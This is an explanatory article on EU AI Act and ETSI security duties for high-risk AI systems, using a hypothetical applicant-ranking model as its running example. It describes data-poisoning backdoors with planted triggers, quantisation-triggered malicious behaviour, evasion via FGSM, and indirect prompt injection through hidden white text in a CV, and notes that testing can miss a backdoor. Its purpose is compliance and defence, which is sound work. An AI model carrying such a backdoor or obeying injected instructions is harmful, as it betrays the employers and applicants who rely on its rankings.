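# Security requirements for high-risk AI systems, from training data to retirement

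## How an AI system can be attacked before and after release

Security requirements for high-risk AI systems are the rules and working practices that keep unauthorised people from reading, changing or disrupting such a system or the process that produces it. In the European Union, high-risk systems are those in categories, such as software that ranks job applicants, that carry the strictest duties short of a ban under the 2024 AI Act. A system's attack surface is every point at which an attacker can read, change or disrupt the system or its production, and for AI much of it exists long before release. An attacker with no access to the finished product may still be able to reach its training data or the laboratory that tests it.

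### From training data to a running system

The core of an AI system is a model, a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. Programmers do not choose those values. A training algorithm computes them from examples. In supervised learning each example pairs an input $x_i$, say a job application, with a label $y_i$, the answer that the model should give. The algorithm then searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

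$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model and $L$ is the loss function, which measures how far an answer lies from its label. The code determines $f$, $L$ and the search method, and the data determines the rest. An attacker who changes some of the pairs can therefore obtain a different $\hat\theta$, and so change how the system behaves, without changing the code. Reviewing the source code will not reveal this attack. The accuracy of the labels also depends on whoever assigned them. The standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), notes that even "ground truth" need not match the real-world value.

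The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data as data used to tune the settings that training does not learn, and testing data as data used to evaluate the system independently before release. Input data are whatever the running system receives. ISO/IEC defines test data as disjoint from the training and validation data. This separation matters because a model can do well on records it has already processed and badly on new ones.

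Developers often start from a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, adjusting its existing parameters by training it further on a more specialised data set. They then build it into a larger system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes the model as one software component among sensors, data stores and other parts. Engineers may compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, for instance by quantisation, which can cut each parameter from 32 bits to 8. Developers usually also give a language model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that guides its answers.

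AI systems are also vulnerable to ordinary software flaws. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the name torchtriton, the same name as a genuine component of the PyTorch machine-learning library. Python's standard installer preferred the public copy, which sent usernames, system settings and personal files to the attackers. Smith and Ingram argue that for an attacker with access, attacks on the software and machinery around a model are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that dominate the academic literature. The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), covers only AI-specific risks and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a company could meet it in full and still have its model taken by someone with a stolen password.

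### An applicant-ranking system and the parties around it

A hypothetical company downloads a language model from a public repository and fine-tunes it on one million past application records to rank job applicants. A contractor has labelled each record "interview" or "reject", the outcome the model should learn to predict. An outside laboratory tests the system, and the company sells it to employers, whose recruiters upload applications and get back a ranked list.

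The European Commission's *Employment* page classes this kind of tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override its ranking, because the ranking remains a primary input to their decision. A tool that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is not classed as high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task.

The AI Act and the European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), use different terms for the parties involved with an AI system. Under the Act, the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer uses a system under their own authority for non-personal purposes. Under the standard, Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators embed and maintain it, and Data Custodians control permissions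 for its data and the data's integrity. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

| Party | Under the AI Act | In the scheme of ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Provider | Developer; Data Custodian for the application records; System Operator too if it hosts or maintains the system |
| Employers | Deployers | System Operators; Data Custodians for the applications they upload; their recruiters are End-users |
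| Supplier of the downloaded model | Third-party supplier; also provider of a general-purpose AI model, if the model is general enough | Developer |
| Labelling contractor | Third-party supplier | Data Custodian, so far as it controls the integrity of the labels |
| Test laboratory | Third-party supplier | No role of its own; an independent security tester |
| Job applicants | Affected persons | Presumably Affected Entities |

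The contractor and the laboratory are not "operators" under the Act, a term that covers providers, deployers and a few commercial intermediaries. The Act affects them through the company, which under the European Commission's *Article 25* must have a written agreement with third parties that supply models, tools, services or components for a high-risk system. *Recital 88*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes model testing and evaluation among those supplies, along with "other aspects of model development", which is broad enough to cover labelling. The exemption for free and open-source suppliers does not extend to general-purpose AI models, so the company may still need an agreement for the model it downloaded for free.

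An employer that puts its own name on the ranking system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider. ETSI defines Affected Entities as those "not directly affected" by an AI system or its decisions. Read literally, this excludes the applicants, whom the ranking affects most, but the "not" is probably a drafting error.

### The five lifecycle stages

ETSI divides a system's life into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, and maps these to stages in ISO/IEC 22989. The mapping omits four of that standard's eight stages. The third column below puts those four where they fit best.

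| ETSI stage | ISO/IEC stage that it maps to | Unmapped stages, by nearest fit | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design and development | Inception | The company settles the tool's purpose, its data needs and the threats to it |
| Development | Design and development | Verification and validation | It obtains the model and the labelled records, fine-tunes, and sends the result to the laboratory |
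| Deployment | Deployment | None | Employers connect the system to their recruitment software |
| Maintenance | Operation and monitoring | Continuous validation; re-evaluation | The system ranks real applicants while the company monitors, patches and retrains it |
| End of life | Retirement | None | The company and the employers delete models, data and settings |

The "maintenance" stage covers the system's whole working life, including periods when nobody is repairing it. The ISO/IEC scheme gives testing its own stage, whereas ETSI puts it under development and adds a reminder under deployment. A contract that requires evidence from "the verification and validation stage" therefore refers to a stage that ETSI's scheme does not have under that name.

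### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists describe damage in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which CEN-CENELEC defines using an older information-security standard. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, organisations or processes. The ranking system loses it if applicants' CVs leak. Integrity means accuracy and completeness, which the system loses if someone rigs the scores. Availability means that authorised users can reach the system and use it on demand, which they cannot do if it stalls on the day of a hiring deadline.

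A model's integrity is harder to check than an ordinary file's. An employer can confirm that it received the model the company released by checking its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. But if somebody corrupted the training data, the hash will still match even though the model is corrupt. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an integrity violation by the system's behaviour, as deliberate interference that makes the system work against its objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants. NIST also points out that the widely used learning algorithms, unlike some cryptography, have no mathematical proof of security. Defences rest largely on experiment, and a new attack can overturn them.

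### The types of attack

The AI Act lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws as AI-specific attacks and weaknesses (European Commission, *Article 15*, paragraph 5).

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Smith and Ingram describe a 2017 experiment in which Gu and colleagues trained a model partly on doctored images of stop signs. When a stop sign carried a small yellow square, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign. Hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger is called a backdoor. In the ranking system, the trigger could be an invented professional certificate. An employee of the labelling contractor could insert the certificate's name into some of the records and label them all "interview". CEN-CENELEC defines data poisoning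 more broadly than the Act and includes the poisoning of data that a system retrieves while it is running.

In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that developers then build into their own system. Zehavi and colleagues (2023), cited by Smith and Ingram, altered the weights of face-recognition networks so that they made errors only on specific people. A model file can also contain ordinary malware. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They exploited Pickle, a file format that can run code when a file is loaded, and models using the same method were still appearing a year later. If the company in the example had loaded one of them, the attacker would have had access to its systems before fine-tuning began.

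Evasion leaves the model alone and works on the input. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) added noise, too faint for people to notice, to a photograph of a school bus, and the model classified the result as an ostrich. An attacker who knows the parameters can compute such noise in one step with the Fast Gradient Sign Method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big)$$

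This attack keeps the model's parameters $\theta$ fixed and shifts every element of the input $x$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, whereas training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it. Attackers who cannot see the parameters can query the model and use its answers to adjust their inputs. A job applicant with access to the scores could do this by hand, rewording a CV until its rank improved. It is unclear how often the mathematical versions work outside a laboratory. Smith and Ingram warn that they may fail in real conditions and that real attackers may not use gradients at all.

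Confidentiality attacks extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a system. Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. Membership inference attacks aim only to determine whether a given record was in the training set. Unusually high confidence in the model's answer suggests that it was. A manager could use such an attack on the ranking system to learn that a member of staff had once applied for a job elsewhere.

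The Act does not define "model flaws". The term can reasonably be read to mean weaknesses in the trained model that nobody planted but that an attacker can exploit. For example, the ranking model might learn from past records that long CVs tended to lead to interviews, and so reward length itself. Anyone who discovered this could pad a CV to rank higher. It is less clear whether the term also covers faults in the code around a model, such as the 2023 vulnerability in LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, which let attackers run arbitrary code. Conventional security has to deal with those faults either way.

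The Act's list does not include prompt injection, but the same paragraph generally requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs, which seems broad enough to cover it. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, to make it act against its intended use. CEN-CENELEC calls the attack direct when the instructions arrive in the attacker's own input to the system, and indirect when they sit in a document or web page that the system processes later. A vulnerability in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant, which came to light in 2025, could have let an attacker use indirect injection to extract data through the documents that guided the model's answers. An applicant could try the same against the ranking system by hiding an instruction to rank them first in white text on a white page.

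### Where an attack enters and where it shows

| Attack | Stage it enters | Stage it usually shows in |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Development, or maintenance if the company retrains on new data | Maintenance, if ever |
| Model poisoning | Development, inside a component that was already corrupt | Maintenance for a backdoor; development for malware that runs on loading |
| Evasion | Maintenance | Maintenance, as isolated wrong outputs |
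| Confidentiality attack | Maintenance, through queries | Maintenance or later, when the information surfaces elsewhere |
| Model flaw | Design or development | Maintenance, when someone exploits it |
| Prompt injection | Maintenance, in a prompt or document | Maintenance, often in the very next output |

Poisoning has the longest delay between attack and discovery. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", and a test can miss it too. Suppose that the invented certificate appears in one application in a million, and that the laboratory tests the system on 10,000 ordinary applications. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 1%. Even then, one odd score among 10,000 would barely move the average, so the laboratory could report accurate results and still pass a compromised system. NIST describes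 a similar delay for attacks on availability, which can begin during training but typically affect users only once the model is in use.

Researchers have built models in which quantisation triggers malicious behaviour through the small distortions that this compression introduces. If the laboratory tests the 32-bit model but the company ships the 8-bit version, the behaviour first appears at deployment. The Act's list also omits tampering with test data or test results, which an attacker could use during development to get any of the planted faults past the laboratory.

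The effects of an attack on training data can appear long afterwards, and to people who don't have the evidence needed to trace it. In the example, a recruiter would be the first to notice weak candidates at the top of the list, but has neither the training records nor the model file. The evidence would be with the contractor, which labelled those records perhaps a year earlier and may since have deleted its copies.

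## Which legal duties apply, and when

The date and the ranking system's classification under the AI Act determine whether the contractor had to keep those records and whether the company had to be able to obtain them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most duties on high-risk systems and reworded several. As of December 2026, the company in the example has until 2 December 2027 to comply with the postponed duties.

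### Whether the system is high-risk, and who answers for it

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body under that law, as some medical devices must. Article 6(2) covers a system whose intended use appears in Annex III, which includes fields such as biometrics, education and employment. Lawyers call the Annex III group stand-alone systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas does in its briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ranking system is in this group because it is a recruitment tool.

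A provider can claim an exemption by arguing that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, as with the searchable CV database. The company could not do this because its system scores applicants on their suitability for a job, which is profiling, and Article 6(3) keeps every Annex III system that profiles people in the high-risk class. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form, but authorities can still ask for the reasoning.

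The company is the provider unless an employer rebrands or substantially modifies the system, in which case the employer becomes the provider of that version. The European Union now requires the original provider to give the employer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The employer needs all of this because it becomes responsible for the security of a model whose training data it has probably never seen.

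A national market surveillance authority would normally supervise the company, but the Commission's AI Office would do so if the company belonged to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is the lower of the two figures for small and medium-sized firms and, since the amendments, for slightly larger "small mid-caps".

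### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

The Act's main security rule is Article 15(5). In the European Commission's online text, it opens by requiring high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Resilience is a lower standard than immunity, so a system that an attacker disrupts for an hour and the company then restores may still comply.

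"Unauthorised third parties" describes an outside hacker better than it describes the contractor's employee, who had permission to edit labels. But that permission did not extend to falsifying them, and the later words on data poisoning apply whoever the attacker is. A provider that left insiders out of its threat assessment would be relying on a very weak interpretation. "Outputs" covers a single rigged ranking, "performance" covers a general decline, and "use" would cover someone turning the ranking tool to another purpose, such as drafting fraudulent emails. The attacker must act "by exploiting system vulnerabilities", and since the word is "system" and not "model", a vulnerability in the page where recruiters upload CVs counts too.

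The next sentence requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". It doesn't specify a minimum score or a list of products to buy. For the ranking system, the circumstances include applicants writing the input themselves and having a strong motive to manipulate it. The risks include the unfair rejection of thousands of people. If nobody can fully secure the model, the wording also lets the provider compensate with protection elsewhere, such as stripping hidden text from each CV before the model reads it. But if no combination of measures reduces the risk enough, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. This may be the outcome for some newer AI techniques.

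The last sentence concerns AI-specific weaknesses. The provider's solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the attacks it lists. "Where appropriate" allows a provider to leave a measure out for a reason: a company that trains its model from scratch has no pre-trained component for anyone to poison. The Act does not define the five verbs, but the invented certificate from the labelling attack shows what each could mean:

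- To prevent the attack, the company limits who can change labels and records every change.
- To detect it, a second team relabels a random sample, and analysts look for rare phrases that almost always go with the label "interview".
- To respond, the company suspends the ranking and warns employers, who go back to reading applications themselves.
- To resolve it, engineers remove the doctored records and retrain the model.
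- "Control for" is the least clear of the five. A sensible reading is that the provider limits the damage from attacks it has not found, for instance by having recruiters read some low-ranked applications at random.

A provider that only filters its training data addresses prevention, but Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act also requires measures, where appropriate, to detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. Detection and response must continue after release, because Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle.

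*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, whether an adversary or an accident causes them. The Act separates these causes, covering errors and faults under robustness in paragraph 4 and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. A test report headed "robustness" may therefore include no attacks, so an assessor should check what the testers did to the inputs.

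### AI agents and the list of attacks

*Regulating AI Agents* (March 2026) argues that Article 15's list of attacks fits agents poorly, and that the Act's risk-management duties partly address this problem. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through other software, such as email or a calendar. Suppose the company's next version also schedules interviews, and a hidden instruction in a CV makes it send one applicant's file to another. The damage comes from the agent's permissions, which would stay the same even if the model were secured against every attack on the list.

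Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to take measures against them. Because it does not list specific attacks, it can include the misuse of an agent's permissions. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it excludes purely commercial harm, such as the theft of an employer's salary plans. The general resilience requirement at the start of Article 15(5) adds a little coverage.

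The 2026 amendments did not change the list, but they mention "Agentic AI" in a new annex of codes that describe which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to examine.

### Security duties in other articles

Much of the protection for a system during production comes from articles that were not written mainly to prevent attacks. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires governance of training, validation and test data, including records of the data's origin and of operations such as labelling and cleaning. All three datasets must be as free of errors as possible. A falsified label is an error, so the company needs a way to find one, and it can use the origin records to identify which contractor and batch to examine.

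The 2026 amendments moved one strict security rule from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Under this rule, the company may exceptionally process data on applicants' ethnicity to check whether the ranking disadvantages an ethnic group. It must use pseudonyms or similar protection, control and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It may not let other parties access the data. Read literally, this prohibits sending the data to the outside test laboratory, so the company would have to run that test itself.

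Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops). Suppose the company keeps updating its model on recruiters' decisions. The poisoned ranking puts holders of the invented certificate at the top, recruiters interview some of them, and those interviews become new examples that favour the certificate. Deleting the contractor's original records would no longer remove the attack. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers a model that stays fixed between yearly retraining runs, though Article 10 also requires the provider to look for bias where outputs influence future inputs.

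The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article specifies minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems. For the ranking system, the company chooses what to log, and a useful log would include the model version and a hash of each application. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Poisoning can take longer than that to discover, so a company that keeps logs only for the minimum period may no longer have the ones it needs to investigate.

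The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the provider to run a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures. These must cover testing before, during and after development, data management from collection to retention, changes to the system, and who is responsible for what. The article mentions security only in the phrase "security-of-supply", which concerns access to resources, but its requirements help security indirectly. For example, if a manager overrides a failed test, the accountability rules should show whether that manager had the authority.

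After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance under a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. An attack counts as a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to an outcome such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company would have to report an attack that poisoned the model so that it systematically rejected women, but probably not one in which an applicant used hidden text to gain one interview. Data-protection law could require a separate report if personal data leaked.

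| Duty under the AI Act | Who must act | Stages it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | All five, as a repeated process |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Provider | Design and development; maintenance when the model is retrained |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider builds it; both keep the logs they control | Development for the capability; maintenance for the records |
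| Feedback loops (Article 15(4)) | Provider | Development, against effects that appear in maintenance |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15(5)) | Provider | Design to maintenance |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | Design to maintenance |
| Use and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Deployment and maintenance |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Maintenance |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider; a deployer must alert the provider | Maintenance |

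End of life receives the least attention. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after release, but no article covers how to delete a model or withdraw an employer's access to it. ETSI's standard does cover end of life.

### The dates

For stand-alone systems, the rules on classification, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers apply from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records this as a postponement from 2 August 2026. For systems in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

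The Act's articles on conformity assessment, monitoring after sale and serious incidents have formally applied since August 2026, because they were not postponed. They appear to cover no systems yet, because the article that defines high-risk systems is among those postponed.

Product manufacturers face two further changes. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and in those areas it may limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 15. The Act's requirements also no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding rules into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

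The exemption for older systems could matter more than the postponement. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's recitals, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. The company could therefore sell its first licence in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15.

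The exemption gives providers a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a redesign would make it safer. Replacing the underlying model would probably end the exemption, but a small software patch probably would not. The recitals of the original Act equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Whether ordinary retraining meets that definition is open to dispute.

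The enacted text sets a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to take the steps needed to comply. The sentence that sets it begins "In any case" and is in the paragraph on older systems, so the natural reading is that it ends their grace period rather than giving new public-sector systems until 2030. A town council that installs the ranking system in 2026 and never changes it has until August 2030, but a council that buys a newly designed system in 2028 needs one that complies from the start.

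### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics, including the company, do this themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists three steps. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. It then verifies that the design and development process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. If all requirements are met, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system.

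The Act does not require the company to have an outsider assess the system at any point, though the company may hire a laboratory to do so. An employer that sees the CE marking on the ranking system knows only that the company has declared its own product compliant. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems by a later legal act.

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and continues its surveillance afterwards. It can obtain access to the training and test data where relevant, demand more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters. An assessor with those powers could search the training records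 for the invented certificate, which someone reading only the company's documents would be unlikely to find.

Biometric providers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For regulated products, the assessment follows the relevant product law. Where that law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements, including cybersecurity.

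A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes in a continuously learning system are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The provider would need to describe the planned changes in some detail, because a statement that "the model may change" would be too vague to qualify.

### What EN 18286 covers

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published European standard supporting the AI Act, EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, when a Commission decision citing it appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows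 the standard is legally assumed to meet the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 covers Article 17 but not Article 15, so a company can follow the standard fully and still sell a model that an applicant can manipulate by hiding a sentence in a CV. The standard requires testing procedures, but judging a particular system's defences requires knowing which attacks the testers tried and what happened. The cybersecurity standard intended to fill this gap, prEN 18282, is still a draft. Until the Commission cites a standard for Article 15, the company must state in its quality management system how it will meet that article and defend its choice.

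Certificates under older management standards cover only part of what Article 17 requires. *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, compared the article with the general quality standard ISO 9001 and the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Neither standard provides a strategy for conformity assessment, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 contains controls for data management, but an organisation can select which ones to apply. An assessor shown an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should therefore ask which controls the company left out.

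### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Its Article 12 gives the high-risk AI systems it covers another way to satisfy the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. A system counts as compliant if the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities both meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

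Because of the condition on the declaration, the company would still have to address data poisoning and the other AI-specific attacks, but would document that work in a different file. This route also does not cover accuracy or robustness, which remain under the AI Act alone.

The 2026 amendments kept the arrangement and added a paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act that repeats the rule. The European Union says the aim was to make the link more visible without affecting how the two laws interact.

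Relying on the Cyber Resilience Act still has two practical limits. It covers products, including the remote processing they depend on, so a ranking tool that employers install is within its scope, but one that exists only as a website may not be. Under the 2024 text, its main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties begin to apply to stand-alone systems. A provider that plans to release in early December 2027 therefore cannot count on the Cyber Resilience Act.

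### Questions for the company

An employer considering the ranking system cannot count on having a notified body's report, because none is required. It can ask the company its own questions, and the company should be able to answer each one with a document.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| When did the first unit of this design go on sale, and what has changed since? | Dated sales record; log of design changes with a judgement on each |
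| Who could change a training label, and how would the company find a false one? | Access records; results of relabelling a random sample |
| Which of the attacks in Article 15(5) did testers try on the version now on sale? | Test reports that name the attacks and carry the hash of the released model |
| How far back could the company investigate a suspicious ranking? | Log retention settings at the company and at the employer |
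| Who can suspend the system, and how do employers find out? | Incident procedure; record of a rehearsal |
| Which requirements does each certificate or declaration cover? | The full certificate with its scope, and separate evidence for Article 15 |

Article 15(5) lists five groups of attacks and weaknesses and applies five verbs to them, which makes 25 combinations. A provider that has worked through the paragraph should have a measure for each combination, or a written reason why none is appropriate. For many systems, detecting data poisoning will be the hardest combination to cover convincingly, because the provider has to show that it could find poisoned data that an attacker designed to escape ordinary tests.

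## What ETSI and other standards bodies require

No standard has been cited for Article 15, so a company that wants an agreed list of security measures can use EN 304 223, which ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute) wrote for AI systems in general. It can also look ahead to prEN 18282, which two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are still writing specifically for Article 15(5).

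### From threat reports to a European Standard

In 2019, ETSI formed a group on securing AI. The group began by publishing reports, which describe problems but don't set requirements. *Problem Statement* (2020) described threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability across the machine-learning lifecycle. *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) examined how developers obtain training data and which existing rules could protect its integrity along the supply chain.

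The requirements came largely from the United Kingdom. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces EN 304 223 to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and to a code of practice on which the UK government consulted in 2024. The government published the code in January 2025 as a voluntary document with 13 principles. ETSI issued its own version, the technical specification TS 104 223, in April 2025. It put a revised text to national standards bodies from 8 September to 8 December and published the result as EN 304 223 the same month. The standard still refers to "the voluntary Code", a remnant of the British original, when explaining the "End-users" role, but does not identify the code or list it among its references.

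Two companion documents support EN 304 223. TR 104 128 gives examples of how to implement the standard, and TS 104 216 covers how to assess whether a system conforms to it. A company can conform without using either. TS 104 216 matters more to an assessor, because EN 304 223 contains no test procedures. When EN 304 223 came out, techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development. An assessor who receives a claim of conformity should therefore ask how the company checked it.

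### What approval as a European Standard adds

An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification by itself, whereas a European Standard has to pass a vote of national standards bodies, which then have to adopt it. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 as a national standard and to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. A company that sells its ranking system in Lisbon and Helsinki should therefore not face conflicting national standards. But the company has to follow EN 304 223 only if a law or a contract requires it.

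TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* reported that ETSI called EN 304 223 the "first globally applicable European Standard (EN) for AI cybersecurity". Countries outside Europe can choose whether to apply it. Australia's security rules for smart devices, which took effect in March 2026, already build on an earlier ETSI standard, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). That standard became binding in Australia through legislation, and EN 304 223 would need similar legislation to become binding there.

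Approval as a European Standard also does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because ETSI did not write EN 304 223 in response to the European Commission's request for standards under the Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it sent that request to CEN and CENELEC. The current version of the request, from 2025, covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. EN 304 223 has no annex matching its provisions to the Act's requirements, and it refers to the Act mainly to explain how ETSI's roles relate to providers and deployers. A market surveillance authority could accept conformity with EN 304 223 as evidence of good practice, but would not have to presume that the system met Article 15.

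ETSI does write harmonised standards for other laws. In the summer of 2026, it sent out 17 draft standards for the Cyber Resilience Act that are meant to give a presumption of conformity, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI launches approval process supporting Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Their numbers also begin with EN 304, so a buyer cannot tell an ETSI standard's legal effect from its number alone.

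### Principles, roles and verbs

EN 304 223 has 13 principles: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for end of life. Most begin by naming the roles primarily responsible. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions in total. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company can conform without following the recommendations. At least one "shall" appears in 49 of the provisions, and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

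| Stage | Principle | Roles primarily responsible | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | 4 of 5 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, System Operators | 8 of 9 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, System Operators | 5 of 7 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, System Operators | 1 of 5 |
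| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | 6 of 7 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, System Operators | 5 of 6 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | 6 of 6 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 of 6 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, System Operators | 2 of 6 |
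| Deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | No line; most provisions name System Operators | 4 of 5 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, System Operators | 2 of 4 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, System Operators | 1 of 4 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, System Operators | 2 of 2 |

These counts give small and large duties equal weight. Still, every provision on the supply chain contains a requirement, while most provisions on testing and monitoring contain only recommendations. A company could meet every monitoring requirement by keeping logs without analysing them, because analysis is only recommended.

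Some "shall" requirements also have conditions that weaken them. The only requirement under principle 4 applies "where human oversight is a risk control", so it does not apply to the company if the company never claims that recruiters' oversight reduces a risk. Developers have to provide security patches only "where possible".

Other requirements are too broad for anyone to fully demonstrate compliance. For example, Developers and System Operators have to ensure that a system can withstand adversarial attacks, with no limit on the attacker's skill or budget. Without a mathematical proof of security, a company can only show which attacks it tried and how the system responded.

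ETSI's introduction includes prompt injection among the threats that justify a separate standard for AI, but the term does not appear in any of the 72 provisions. Several cover it indirectly, such as the requirement to check and sanitise inputs. Hidden text in a CV is an obvious attack on the ranking system, and an assessor would have to work out the specific test for it from these general provisions.

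### What the wording means for testing

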